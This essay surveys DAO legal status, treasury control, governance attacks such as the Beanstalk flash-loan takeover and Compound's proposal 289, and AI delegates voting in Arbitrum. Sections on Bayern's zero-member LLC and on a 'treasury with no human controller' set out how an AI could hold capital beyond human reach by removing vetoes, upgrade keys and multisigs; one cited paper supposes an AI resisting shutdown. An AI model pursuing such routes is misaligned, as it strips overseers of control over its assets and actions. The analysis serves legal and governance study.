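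The most detailed reasoning is in *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (Chhabria, 2024). Lido pools its users' ether and stakes it, which means pledging it as collateral to help run Ethereum in return for rewards. Users get 90 percent of the rewards, the operators who run the computers get 5 percent, and Lido keeps 5 percent. According to the complaint, Lido had staked more than $30 billion of ether, which would bring it about $50 million a year. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 of Lido's tokens on an exchange, sold them at a loss, and sued the DAO and four investment firms over the sale of unregistered securities.

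A company called Dolphin CL appeared in the case to argue that Lido was only software. It said that anyone could copy the code and run another Lido, and that a set of smart contracts cannot hire anybody. Chhabria answered that Samuels was suing the people who operated one particular copy of the code, not the code itself, and that the complaint described an organization that made decisions by vote, kept a treasury and had more than 70 employees.

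The investors argued that Lido was nothing like a partnership. In California a new partner normally needs the consent of all the others, but anybody can buy a Lido token. Chhabria held that this rule applies only when partners haven't agreed otherwise, and that the founders could have agreed to open entry simply by designing the DAO that way. The investors also pointed out that nobody had agreed to share profits. He replied that shared profits are evidence of a partnership, not a requirement. Lido had never distributed its income to token holders, but the complaint alleged that the founders planned to.

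A DAO member who cannot demand a share of the surplus today may still be a co-owner of a business run for profit. If a court ultimately finds that the DAO is a partnership, the treasury has a legal owner and the partners have a claim to what it earns, unless they have agreed otherwise.

Chhabria did not treat every token holder as a partner. Samuels had argued that the partners were those who could take a meaningful part in running the business. Chhabria kept Paradigm, Dragonfly and Andreessen Horowitz in the case. Andreessen Horowitz had bought $70 million of tokens and announced that it would take part in governance. He dismissed Robot Ventures because the complaint showed only that it had bought some tokens and praised the project. The Defiant quotes Miles Jennings, the general counsel of Andreessen Horowitz's crypto fund, as saying that under the ruling even posting in a forum could make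 somebody liable. The order doesn't support a reading that broad, though it leaves room for the court to find more partners later in the case, perhaps including everyone who voted.

The Lido ruling came eight days before the Tornado Cash ruling, and the two are compatible. Nobody could alter the Tornado Cash pools, whereas in Lido's case people voted, hired staff and collected fees, and the judge focused on those people rather than on the code. A DAO that needs votes to spend its money is therefore unlikely to remain an organization without a legal form, at least if it runs a business.

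On May 1, 2026, a federal court in New York barred Arbitrum DAO from moving 30,766 ether, then worth about $71 million, according to Unchained. Arbitrum is a network built on top of Ethereum, and a security council that acts for its DAO had frozen the ether after a hack of another project, Kelp. Families with three unpaid terrorism judgments against North Korea, totaling more than $877 million, had requested the order, arguing that the ether was North Korea's property.

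On the families' behalf and with the court's permission, Gerstein addressed a restraining notice and three writs of execution to "Arbitrum DAO" in *[Constitutional] AIP*, a thread on the DAO's own forum about releasing the ether. The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* reports that token holders approved the release but that the order would probably block the transfer. Aave LLC, a company connected with a large lending service, asked the court to reconsider because the claims about who had carried out the hack were unproven.

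ForkLog reports that the suit lists the DAO as a temporary owner of the ether, and mentions a classification of the DAO as a general partnership. A court can order a freeze without settling that classification. Holding the ether does not make the DAO its owner, since theft victims normally keep their title. But the court was willing to address an order to a DAO by name before anybody had shown that it was a company.

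### Companies and associations for DAOs

A DAO's members can choose a legal form before a court chooses one for them. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, on Eric Goldman's blog, recommends this after the Lido ruling, because someone who buys a token later could otherwise take on almost limitless liability for things that happened before the purchase. A legal wrapper, an entity set up to act in law for the DAO, limits that risk. It also gives the treasury an owner, provided the DAO transfers its assets to the wrapper.

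| Legal form | Who has title | Whether members may take profits | People it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| General partnership | The partnership | Yes | At least two partners |
| Wyoming DAO company (2021) | The company | Yes | Members |
| Wyoming nonprofit association for DAOs (2024) | The association | No, but it may pay them for services | At least 100 members |
| Marshall Islands DAO company (2022) | The company | Yes if for-profit, no if nonprofit | Members and a local agent |
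| Cayman foundation company (2017) | The foundation | Generally no | Directors, and a supervisor if there are no members |

Wyoming's DAO company is a limited liability company (LLC) with special rules. Its members risk what they put in and can divide the profits. An algorithm may manage the company, but the legislature did not want such a company to run forever without people. So it must use smart contracts that can be updated, and it dissolves if it approves no proposal and takes no action for a year.

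Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* discusses a DAO statute that requires that people be able to update the code. It notes that changeable contracts may fall within the Treasury's sanctions power, which the unchangeable Tornado Cash pools escaped. A DAO may therefore have to give up unchangeable code, the feature that made the pools impossible to own, to get a recognized legal form.

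The nonprofit association is closer to capital without a claimant. It is a separate legal person that can own property, and its members are not liable for its debts merely because they are members. It may run a profitable business, but it has to spend the profits on its nonprofit purpose and may not pay dividends. An association that earns $2 million a year from trading fees can use the money to fund software and pay reasonable compensation for work, including voting, but it can't send each member a share just for holding tokens. Compensation will need checking, because a generous payment for a few minutes of voting looks much like a dividend. Uniswap's DAO voted to adopt the nonprofit association form in 2025.

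Marshall Islands law lets a DAO choose between a for-profit company and a nonprofit one, which can't distribute its earnings. A Cayman foundation company can continue without members if its constitution allows that and a supervisor oversees the directors. Its founders can name beneficiaries without giving them any right to sue for money. Such a foundation could own an AI's wallet and keep everything the AI earns. The creator of the chatbot Truth Terminal plans a foundation for the chatbot's assets.

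In all of these forms, people are still in charge. A foundation's directors can overrule the AI, and a founder who wants to remove the directors too has to find a different kind of company.

### A company with no members

The best-known attempt at this is Shawn Bayern's *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). Bayern, an American law professor, noticed that an LLC can give its managers almost any instructions through its operating agreement, the private contract that sets its internal rules. An AI cannot own anything. An LLC can, and its operating agreement can require it to do whatever an AI decides. The method has four steps:

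1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement under which the company acts as a specified program directs.
3. The person transfers the assets to the company, including the program's computer or the money to rent one.
4. The person resigns, so that the company has no members.

If this works, the company legally owns the money and can sign contracts and go to court, while the program decides what the company does. No member can dismiss the program, demand a dividend or sell the business. None of this requires the law to recognize an AI as a person.

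The resignation is a problem because, under the uniform act on which many American states have modeled their LLC laws, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. But most of the act's rules are defaults that an operating agreement can replace. The act lists the exceptions, and the 90-day rule is not among them. On Bayern's reading, an agreement could therefore state that the company will continue with no members.

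Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes on AI, rejects this reading in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). He argues that existing LLC laws do not let an AI system effectively gain legal personality. The 90 days make sense as a grace period, for example to give heirs time to take over after a sole member dies. It would be strange if legislators had allowed companies to exist forever without members by leaving one item off a list. The act also defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the members, so it is unclear whose agreement could still override the statute after the last member had left.

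Bayern's second design avoids the 90-day rule. A founder sets up two companies, makes each the sole member of the other, puts an AI in charge of both through their operating agreements, and then leaves. Each company still has a member, so the arrangement satisfies the literal text of the statute.

A judge might still refuse to accept two companies that own each other and have no human owners. American judges often read business statutes literally because people need to rely on those statutes when they form companies, but judges can also dissolve a company set up for an unlawful purpose. No court appears to have ruled on either of Bayern's designs.

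Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, thought such doubts would matter little in practice. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he argued that states and countries compete to register companies for the fees, so they have little reason to ask who or what controls one. A company formed in the most permissive place can usually do business elsewhere, because other jurisdictions apply its home jurisdiction's law to its internal affairs. If one legislature banned companies run by algorithms, founders could register in another jurisdiction.

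LoPucki expected companies run by algorithms to do best in crime and terrorism. An algorithm can't go to prison, so its advantage over human managers is greatest where the penalties are most severe. His point about anonymity has since become stronger in the United States. Congress had required most small companies to report who ultimately owns or controls them, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the country.

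He makes a stronger case that somebody could register such a company than that the company would last. In the United States, a company needs a registered agent, a person or firm that accepts legal papers for it. It also has to file reports and pay fees, and the state can dissolve it if it doesn't. An AI could pay the registered agent's yearly bill, but the registered agent can resign when a scandal breaks, and a bank can close the account if nobody can give it a human owner's name. Because the company legally owns its assets, a creditor can also sue it and seek those assets.

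Under Bayern's route, the company has clear title to the coins, but it can also be sued. It would therefore be of some use to a founder who wants to keep the surplus away from every human being, but a founder who mainly wants to keep the money away from courts would be better off without it.

### Legal personality for the AI itself

Some writers would skip the company and make the AI itself a legal person. Companies are already legal persons, so this would not require deciding whether an AI is conscious. Qu and colleagues describe a limited version in which an agent could be a defendant and pay fines, and would have to carry insurance or post a bond. The reason is that a court ordering compensation needs a party with assets, and the original developer may have disappeared or lost control of the agent years earlier.

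If an agent with a $50,000 bond cheated a customer out of $8,000, the customer could sue the agent and collect from the bond without proving which of several programmers was at fault. This would help most with agents that copy and change themselves, since a later copy's behavior may have little to do with the first developer's code.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose letting advanced AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for wrongs. They argue that an AI with its own goals and no rights has little to lose by fighting the people who could switch it off. If it could keep what it earned by trading, it would have a reason to remain peaceful. They accept AI-held capital in return for this cooperation. The proposal depends on AI systems responding to those incentives, and on people keeping enough power that trading with them remains worthwhile.

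The main argument against legal personhood for AI agents is that people would use them to avoid liability. A developer could give an agent $1,000 and a risky task, take the profits through consulting fees, and let the agent go bankrupt if it harmed someone. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made this objection in *Of, For, and By the People* (2017), and added that people whose rights an artificial person violated might have no effective way to hold it to account. Companies can also shield their owners, but human directors can lose their jobs or go to prison.

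Qu and colleagues also worry about a liability shield. They would allow an agent's funds to be seized and would keep liability for anyone who helps deploy the agent or benefits from it, especially if they left out required safeguards. Plaintiffs can already sue developers under present law. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a product liability suit against the makers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide.

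No legislature appears to have granted AI legal personhood, and legislators have mostly moved against it. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the EU consider an "electronic person" status for the most sophisticated robots, but by 2020 it opposed the idea. Idaho ruled out personhood for AI in 2022, and in 2024 Utah barred its government bodies from recognizing it.

A ban on AI personhood does not stop Bayern's method, because the legal person in it is the company. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by prohibiting AI systems from owning property or serving as a company's director, officer or manager. A founder could try to get around such a law by appointing a human manager who approves everything the AI proposes, and the state would then have to prove who was really making the decisions.

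## Who controls a DAO's treasury

Most DAOs publish every vote along with the address that cast it, so anyone can check how a spending decision was made. The records show that people, usually only a few, control the large treasuries. A DAO's code can make them follow a set procedure, but in about half of the large DAOs it doesn't, because a committee holds the keys and a vote is only a request to that committee.

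### From proposal to payment

Compound, a lending service on Ethereum, has a voting system that many other DAOs copied. It has issued 10 million tokens, called COMP, and each can carry one vote. In 2024 a payment from its treasury took six steps:

1. Token holders activate their votes by delegating them, either to their own address or to somebody else's. A delegate can vote with the tokens but can't sell them, and the holder can take the votes back.
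2. Someone with 25,000 votes publishes a proposal that contains the exact transfer.
3. After two days, the contract records how many votes each address has, and voting opens for about three days.
4. The proposal passes if it gets more votes for than against, and at least 400,000 votes for. This minimum is the quorum.
5. Anyone can send the transaction that moves the approved proposal into a timelock, where it waits two days.
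6. Anyone can send the transaction that makes the payment.

Compound's quorum is 4 percent of all COMP, so the holders of 4 percent can spend the treasury if nobody votes against them. The 25,000-vote threshold for making a proposal mainly keeps out spam.

Other DAOs differ at almost every step. For *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) read the contract code and documentation of 48 active Ethereum DAOs with very large treasuries. In 19 of them, only holders with enough votes can make proposals. In 13, only addresses on an approved list can make proposals, so even a majority of token holders could not start a vote without help from somebody on the list.

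Half of the 48 DAOs vote on the blockchain, as Compound does. The other half use a website called Snapshot, and almost all of those rely on a multisig, typically held by well-known members, to make the payments.

Voting on Snapshot is free, while a vote on the blockchain costs a transaction fee, which may be more than a small holder thinks the vote is worth. Uniswap's DAO holds a free Snapshot poll first and a binding blockchain vote later. More people vote in the poll, but the binding vote counts more tokens because the large holders take part in it.

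Some DAOs let a proposal pass unless enough token holders object. Lido has a fast procedure that works this way, which only approved addresses can start. It suits routine payments but leaves most of the power with whoever writes the proposals.

Even when a contract makes a payment automatically, the money often goes to people who decide what to do with it next. In 2026 the DAO behind the Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which gives blockchain addresses readable names, approved a transfer of 90,000 of its tokens and 5 ether. According to the proposal, avsa.eth's *[EP 6.48] [Executable] Delegation Incentives Program (Funding Transfer)*, the money would go to a multisig run by the DAO's stewards, who would distribute it over three months. The contract could enforce the transfer, but not what the stewards did with the money.

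### Powers beside the vote

Several other powers can override a vote or make one unnecessary. The most direct is a veto. Pahari and colleagues found that 11 of the DAOs that vote on the blockchain let a particular address, usually a multisig, cancel a proposal before it takes effect. In one case outside their sample, a proposal to take control of the treasury of Venus, a lending service, had a majority of the votes, but the holder of the veto cancelled it. That saved the treasury, but a few people had overruled a vote that followed the rules.

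The power to upgrade a contract can matter more than a veto. If a multisig has that power instead of the voters, its members could install a program that sends the whole treasury to themselves. Emergency committees have similar powers so that they can respond to a hack within hours instead of waiting a week for a vote. Arbitrum's security council used such powers to freeze the stolen ether that was later disputed in a New York court.

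Some assets that a DAO relies on are not on a blockchain. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance*, a *Management Science* paper by Han, Lee and Li, notes that many prominent DAOs are paired with foundations and development companies, such as the Uniswap Foundation and Uniswap Labs. A smart contract cannot empty a foundation's bank account or transfer a trademark registered to a company, because a director or officer has to sign. If that person refuses, token holders can stop funding the foundation or company, but whether they can sue depends on the foundation's constitution and local law.

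### How few voters it takes

Han, Lee and Li collected Snapshot votes from July 2020 to September 2024 for 570 DAOs that had each put at least ten proposals to a vote. On average, the three largest voters cast 68 percent of all votes. In three quarters of the weekly observations, the top three cast at least 48 percent. The median number of voters was 28. In a typical DAO, two or three people who agree can therefore pass a proposal if they meet the quorum.

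While that study counts votes cast, a second paper by the Max Planck team, *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026), measures the votes that people could cast. In 39 of the same 48 DAOs, the ten largest holders had more than half of the voting power, according to its Ethereum data from 1 September 2025.

Many tokens are never used to vote. Of the 48 DAOs, 36 require holders to register their tokens before voting, as Compound does through delegation. On average, holders had registered only 21 percent of eligible tokens. Many of the others were on exchanges or in lending contracts, which often cannot pass on a customer's vote. In 14 of the 36 DAOs, these exchanges and contracts held more tokens than holders had registered.

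According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of AI agents and blockchains, average participation in DAO votes is 6.3 percent, and the top tenth of voters have 76 percent of the voting power. The people who manage proposals also made returns 9.5 percent above the market's around the time they published their proposals, which suggests that some traded on inside information. An insider can thus profit from a DAO's decisions without taking anything from its treasury.

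All of these studies count addresses rather than people. One trader can split tokens among thirty wallets, which makes power look more dispersed than it is. Studies can also overstate concentration when an exchange holds a million customers' tokens at one address, at least while the exchange doesn't vote. In 2022 Binance, the largest exchange, registered customers' tokens to vote in Uniswap's DAO. It withdrew after an outcry and called the registration a mistake. Lido requires no registration, and Pahari and colleagues argue that Binance holds enough Lido tokens to decide any vote there.

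The same investors also appear in several DAOs. *Concentration in Governance Control Across Decentralised Finance Protocols* (Eisermann, Campajola and colleagues, 2025) uses monthly snapshots of who held the tokens of 15 finance protocols from January 2021 to June 2022 to find pairs of tokens that shared more holders than chance would explain. The shared holders of a pair never numbered more than about 300 addresses, but together they held up to 34 percent of the supply, averaged over the two tokens. In most pairs, institutions held most of this share. Because the study measures holdings rather than votes, it shows which holders could have coordinated but not whether they did.

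### When a large holder gains from harming the rest

A few large holders might run a treasury well, since they lose the most if their tokens become worthless. Han, Lee and Li model when that incentive fails. Suppose a proposal would give a large holder a private gain $B$ but reduce the value of everyone's tokens. In simplified form, the holder pushes it through if

$$B > \theta P y + C,$$

where $P$ is the value of all the tokens, $\theta$ is the fraction of it that the proposal destroys, $y$ is the holder's share of the tokens, and $C$ is the extra trading cost of getting the missing votes. The model assumes that this cost grows with the square of the amount traded, because large purchases push up the price.

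For example, suppose the tokens are worth $100 million, and the proposal would destroy 10 percent of that value but gain the holder $4 million. Everyone else votes against it, so the holder needs half of all tokens. If buying 20 percent of the tokens costs $0.8 million more than they are worth, buying 45 percent costs about $4 million extra.

| Holder's share at the start | Loss on own tokens | Extra cost of reaching half | Total cost | Worth it for a $4 million gain? |
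|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.5 million | $4.05 million | $4.55 million | No |
| 30% | $3 million | $0.8 million | $3.8 million | Yes |
| 60% | $6 million | none | $6 million | No |

The most dangerous holder is one with a medium-sized stake, who is close to control but would bear only part of the damage. In practice, a much smaller stake can be dangerous, because most holders don't vote. If holders of only 10 percent of the tokens vote against a proposal, holders of slightly more than 10 percent can pass it.

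Han, Lee and Li test the model by comparing how concentrated a DAO's votes are in one week with how much its users' deposits grow in the next. They measure concentration by adding up the squares of the voters' shares. The sum is 1 if one voter casts every vote, and 0.38 if three voters cast 50, 30 and 20 percent. They report that a rise of one standard deviation, or 0.27, goes with weekly growth 3.9 percentage points lower.

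That figure seems too high for a typical DAO. It comes from only one of the two concentration terms in the paper's equation, and the other term partly offsets it. With both terms included, the same rise from the average level of 0.32 is associated with growth about 1.2 points lower. It is also unclear whether concentration causes slower growth, because small holders may stop voting when they see a service failing. To address this, the paper uses token giveaways, which spread votes more widely, but a giveaway could attract deposits for other reasons.

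### Beanstalk and votes bought on credit

In the model, the holder owns some of the tokens and loses money when their value falls. But in April 2022, someone took over Beanstalk, a stablecoin project on Ethereum, while owning almost none of it.

Beanstalk gave votes to people who deposited assets with it, and the votes counted immediately. Its emergency procedure let a two-thirds majority pass a proposal and carry it out at once if the proposal was at least a day old. An attacker published a proposal to transfer Beanstalk's assets, waited a day, and then borrowed about $1 billion through flash loans.

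A flash loan begins and ends within a single transaction. If the borrower doesn't repay it, the whole transaction fails and the loan never takes effect, so the lender needs no collateral and doesn't have to know the borrower. The attacker borrowed the money, deposited it, received more than two-thirds of the votes, passed the proposal, took the assets and repaid the loans, all in one transaction.

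The lending service Aave charged a 0.09 percent fee at the time, so borrowing $1 billion cost $900,000. The attacker took roughly $80 million. Beanstalk put its total loss at about $182 million, partly because its own coin collapsed. In the model's terms, $y$ was close to zero, so the attacker didn't care how much value the proposal destroyed.

Compound's rules would have stopped this method. Compound counts the votes that an address had when voting opened, so a borrower would have to keep the loan for longer than one transaction and put up collateral for it. The rules would not stop someone who bought the tokens before voting opened.

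### Compound's proposal 289

In July 2024 a trader known as Humpy and a group called the Golden Boys tried to move 499,000 COMP, then worth about $24 million, from Compound's treasury into an investment product the group had created. Proposal 289 was the third version of the plan. The first two had failed, with fewer votes against the second than the first.

Pahari and colleagues traced the votes to 29 wallets that had built up their holdings over the previous four months. The wallets received 563,790 COMP from four exchanges and another 118,089 borrowed through Compound itself. Members of Compound's forum suspected that the group had about 325,000 tokens, less than half of what it actually held.

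Until 34 minutes before voting closed, the proposal had about 118,600 votes in favor, far below the quorum of 400,000. An opponent who checked would have seen little reason to pay a fee to vote against it. Then 563,591 more votes in favor arrived, the last eight minutes before the deadline. The proposal passed by fewer than 50,000 votes, with 682,191 in favor, which was less than 7 percent of all COMP.

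At the July price, the tokens from the exchanges were worth about $27 million, slightly more than the $24 million at stake. But the group still owned the tokens after the vote and could have sold them. If the price had fallen by a fifth, the group would have lost about $5 million, compared with the $24 million it could influence.

It is debatable whether this was an attack. The proposal was public, its supporters had bought or borrowed their votes, and they broke no rule in the code. Critics called it an attempt to take the treasury. The two-day timelock delayed the payment and gave both sides time to negotiate, and Humpy withdrew the proposal in return for a plan to share Compound's income with token holders.

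### Defences

After the vote, Compound's token holders gave a trusted party the power to veto proposals. Beanstalk went further by giving up automatic voting before it relaunched in August 2022, leaving a multisig of community members to carry out the results of votes held elsewhere.

Pahari and colleagues examined 28 incidents collected by earlier researchers and identified ten in which somebody acquired enough tokens to force a vote. Five of the ten failed, all because a trusted party could block the proposal. But a veto only helps if somebody is watching for harmful proposals. Yuan Finance's veto holder didn't block the one that hurt the DAO.

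Other defences work without a trusted party. Lido accepts only "no" votes on the last day of voting. Angle, Origin and Frax extend the voting period by two days if a proposal reaches its quorum late. Either rule would probably have given Compound's other holders time to respond. No other DAO in the sample had either rule. Seven DAOs, including Uniswap and Gitcoin, had the same three weaknesses as Compound in 2024: votes that anyone could buy quickly, no protection against a late rush, and nobody with a veto.

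Fifteen of the 48 DAOs require voters to lock up their tokens, some for years. A buyer who damages such a DAO can't sell before the price falls. Pahari and colleagues found that none of the DAOs that require locking had suffered a takeover through purchased tokens. Han and colleagues found that deposits grew 5.6 to 7.2 percentage points faster per week in DAOs with token locking. However, these DAOs often pay people to lock their tokens, and the payments could attract deposits whether or not locking improves the voting.

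Locking has concentrated power in a different way. Curve, an exchange, gives the most votes and income to holders who lock their tokens for four years. The rule was meant to prevent one party from buying a majority of the votes. But many small holders would rather have the income and be free to sell, so they hand their tokens to a service called Convex. Convex locks the tokens, gives the holders a substitute they can sell, passes on most of the income and keeps the votes. Convex had 53 percent of the votes in Curve and 46 percent in Frax. Similar services had 57 percent in Angle and 65 percent in Balancer.

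Delegation has a similar drawback. It helps a DAO reach its quorum, but in a fifth of the 48 DAOs, the top ten addresses' share of the voting power was at least 5 percentage points higher with delegation than without it. The ENS program pays people to delegate to active voters because idle tokens leave the DAO open to a takeover, but those voters will gain more power as more people delegate to them.

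### AI delegates

If most people don't vote because it takes too long to read the proposals, an AI could read them and vote on their behalf. The largest documented trial, Event Horizon, began as a project to give people with few tokens a say. In September 2024 Arbitrum's token holders delegated 7 million votes from their treasury to it. Delegates had about 320 million votes in March 2025, according to Dune's *Arbitrum DAO*, so Event Horizon had roughly 2 percent of them.

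Few people used these votes. Event Horizon reported in its forum updates that about 7 people typically voted on a proposal before the delegation, and that an average of 15.2 voted on each of five later proposals. If these later voters shared the power equally, each controlled about 460,000 of the DAO's votes.

Event Horizon then turned to AI agents that vote for people, calling the human voter an emperor and the agent a consul. The emperor describes their general wishes in a chat, and the consul votes accordingly until the emperor changes the instructions. The agents could also explain their votes and write forum comments, according to the project's *Agentic Governance Initiative [AGI]*.

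The token holders had never approved this change. In May 2025 L2BEAT, a research group that votes as a delegate, asked them to approve it but to cut the delegation to 100,000 votes, too few to swing a decision. L2BEAT's *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool* also listed the options of leaving the 7 million votes in place or taking them all back. Event Horizon supported a review.

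One delegate had doubts about AI voters but preferred to leave the votes in place. Arbitrum was struggling to reach its quorum and planned to lower it from 5 to 4.5 percent, and losing 7 million active votes would cancel out much of the benefit. A DAO with low turnout may therefore want to keep an AI voter because it always votes, whether or not it votes well.

The holders chose the cut. According to a follow-up in the *Proposal to Adjust* thread, holders of slightly more than 3 percent of the eligible tokens took part in the vote, and a committee began returning 6.9 million tokens to the treasury. The AI agents could vote only as long as the human holders let them, and they never had a key to the treasury.

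Other projects have offered or proposed similar things:

- DeGov, a maker of voting software, offers an AI delegate that studies a proposal and votes before the deadline. *Does IOTA plan to explore Agentic Delegators?*, a promotional forum post, lists ENS's DAO among its live uses, but an AI can be a delegate there with very few votes.
- The NEAR Foundation, which supports the NEAR blockchain, drafted a plan for AI assistants, then AI delegates, then agents that manage committees and carry out standing policies such as rebalancing a treasury. NEAR Foundation's *[Draft] AI Governance Product Roadmap* includes a veto that only humans could use. Its author hoped for a first AI delegate by the end of March 2026 but expected it to take years for AI delegates to have most of the votes, if they ever do.
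- In March 2026 an AI agent called Jmai asked Sneed DAO to recognize AI agents as members. In *Motion to Formally Recognize AI Agents as Participating Members of Sneed DAO*, Jmai reported that it could already tip other users in the DAO's tokens and vote on forum posts with tokens of its own.

These trials mostly concern votes rather than control of a budget. Shen and colleagues looked for agents that adjust a DAO's voting rules or incentives based on past participation. They found the idea in vendors' marketing but could not verify any deployment.

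In simulations reported in *DAO-AI* (2025), an AI agent given past proposals, forum discussions and market data voted in line with the final result about 93 percent of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the DAOs approved proposals. If they approved 93 percent, a program that always voted yes would do equally well. Agreement with past votes also doesn't show how an agent would respond to a proposal like 289, which was written by a hostile group that could also have written forum posts aimed at the agents.

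### A treasury with no human controller

*QOC DAO* (2025) describes a DAO that, in its last stage, would make decisions without human votes or review. AI agents representing different groups of stakeholders would score each proposal against weighted criteria, and the combined score would be the final decision. Somebody would still have to choose the criteria and their weights before the agents start. Doubling the weight on short-term income, for example, could change every later decision.

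To remove human control of its treasury, an existing DAO would have to let its contract carry out decisions directly, without a multisig. Nobody could hold a veto, emergency powers or an upgrade key. AI agents would need enough votes of their own to defeat human opposition, because people can take back votes they delegate, as Arbitrum's holders did. Arbitrum's delegates had 320 million votes in early 2025, so agents would have needed over 160 million for a majority, about 23 times what Event Horizon was lent.

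No rule prevents agents from buying that many tokens. *Toward Web 4.0* reports that no current DAO limits the voting power of AI agents. But the agents would need the money, and human holders could respond by registering idle tokens, buying more, or voting to issue new ones. Of the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied, 19 set no limit on new tokens.

Removing the human safeguards would also make the treasury easier for people to capture. The vetoes and committees that keep a DAO under human control also stopped half of the takeovers by purchased votes. Without them, anyone who could buy or borrow enough tokens could take control. DXdao, another DAO in the sample, avoids that with voting tokens that nobody can transfer. If AI agents held a majority of such tokens, no outsider could buy control from them.

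A simpler design would drop voting and give one AI agent's address the sole power to spend. No majority of token holders could overrule the agent, but anyone who could copy its key or change its instructions would control the treasury.

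## What DAO treasuries have accumulated and how they have used it

The argument's third premise is that the surplus goes back into the assets because nobody may withdraw it. No AI has managed a large fund for long enough to test this, but DAOs have had treasuries since 2016, and blockchains record most of what went into them and what came out. *The rise and fall of DAOstack* (Davó, 2025) cites a tracking site's figure of $24 billion for the total held in DAO treasuries in February 2024. Such totals usually include tokens that the DAOs created themselves, which tend to make up most of the sum.

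### Why a DAO's own token is not savings

In *A New Mental Model for Defi Treasuries* (2021), the pseudonymous crypto researcher Hasu argues that a DAO should not count the market value of tokens it has issued to itself as money it holds. Hasu compares these tokens to shares that a company has authorized but not yet sold. A company whose shares trade at $10 does not gain $1 billion when its shareholders authorize it to issue 100 million new ones.

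Suppose a DAO reports a treasury of $1 billion. Its own token makes up 82 percent (82 million tokens at $10 each), and the other $180 million is half stablecoins and half ether. The DAO spends $30 million a year and has no income. The table shows what happens if the token's price falls by 75 percent, and then if ether also falls by half.

| | Before | Own token falls 75% | Ether also falls 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
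| Own tokens | $820 million | $205 million | $205 million |
| Outside assets | $180 million | $180 million | $135 million |
| Reported total | $1,000 million | $385 million | $340 million |
| Years of spending, by the reported total | 33 | 13 | 11 |
| Years of spending, by outside assets alone | 6 | 6 | 4.5 |

The DAO could make its outside assets last longer by selling its own tokens. To cover its costs, it would need to sell 3 million tokens a year at $10 each, or 12 million at $2.50. Its 82 million tokens would last about 27 years at the higher price and 7 at the lower, assuming the sales didn't lower the price, which large sales do. In an essay on the website Uncommon Core, Hasu estimates that one large sale of Uniswap's token, UNI, would have moved the price by almost 80 percent, even through a service that searches many markets for buyers. Without its own tokens, Uniswap's treasury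 was worth about zero, and only Lido and Maker (now called Sky) had more than $50 million in other assets.

A DAO can still raise money in an emergency by selling new tokens of its own. When the price of ether crashed in March 2020, MakerDAO lost several million dollars on its loans. It created about 21,000 new tokens and auctioned them for 5.3 million of its dollar stablecoins, much as a company sells new shares to repair its balance sheet. Existing holders bore the loss because each of their tokens became a smaller fraction of the total supply.

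*DAO Annual Report|DAO Treasury Analysis in 2023*, by a pseudonymous author, concludes that a DAO doesn't get richer by issuing tokens and holding them in its own treasury, whether the token is compared to a currency or a share. A central bank doesn't get richer by printing notes and keeping them in a vault, and a company doesn't get richer by authorizing shares.

### What the largest treasuries contain

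In September 2023, DAOs' own tokens made up 81.67 percent of the 20 largest DAO treasuries, according to Blockchain Research Lab's *How are you DAOing?* (2023). The average treasury was worth $478 million with these tokens and about $88 million without them. Arbitrum and Uniswap had two of the three largest treasuries and held almost no other assets. The *DAO Annual Report* put the share of own tokens at 90 percent for the 60 largest DAOs at the end of 2023. DL News' *Why DAOs are cashing out their tokens just as prices rise* (2024) cites a report finding that almost two-thirds of the 25 largest DAOs had more than 90 percent of their treasuries in their own token.

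The proportions had barely changed by February 2026, when DL News counted $5.6 billion in 25 DAO treasuries, using blockchain data compiled with the tracking firm DefiLlama. About 80 percent was in the DAOs' own tokens, leaving roughly $1.1 billion in other assets. Stablecoins, the most useful asset for paying bills, totaled $230 million, most of it held by Aave and CoW Swap. Eleven of the 25 DAOs held less than 1 percent of their treasuries in stablecoins. Uniswap's treasury was worth $1.05 billion, of which 99.9 percent was its own token, UNI.

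Two discrepancies call for some caution with these figures, though neither changes the overall picture much. The report gives the share of own tokens as 80 percent in one place and 86 percent in another. It also lists 76 percent of Gnosis's treasury as Gnosis's own token, whereas Blockchain Research Lab found more than 70 percent in ether in 2023. Gnosis may have changed its holdings, but the two teams also likely counted different wallets.

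Balancer, an exchange on Ethereum, had about $5.6 million in its main wallets in June 2025, according to an itemized account for its members (Xeonus (2025), in *[BIP-850] DAO Treasury Assets Migration*). About $2.8 million was in its own token and $0.5 million in stablecoins. Balancer's treasury is smaller than Uniswap's and has a much lower share of its own token, which fits the *DAO Annual Report*'s finding that the largest treasuries tend to have the highest shares.

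DAOs could fix this by selling some of their tokens while prices are high, and a few have. By February 2026, Aave had reduced its own token to 41 percent of its treasury and held another third in stablecoins. Most DAOs don't sell, because the tokenholders who would have to approve a sale expect it to lower the price of their own tokens. Arbitrum's holders voted in April 2024 to convert 35 million of the DAO's tokens into steadier investments, and the process took almost four months from the proposal to the final vote.

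So even when token holders take nothing out, their interest in the token's price affects what the treasury holds. A manager who owned no tokens might have sold the treasury's tokens in 2021 and bought government bonds.

### Where growth has come from

It helps to track the outside assets alone. If $A$ is their value, then over a year

$$\Delta A = F + R + S - C - D,$$

where $F$ is fee income, $R$ is the return on the outside assets (including changes in their price), $S$ is money from selling own tokens, $C$ is running costs and $D$ is payments to token holders. A rise in the price of the DAO's own token doesn't appear, because it adds nothing to $A$ until somebody buys the tokens. Self-perpetuating capital has to manage without $S$, which is new money from outside.

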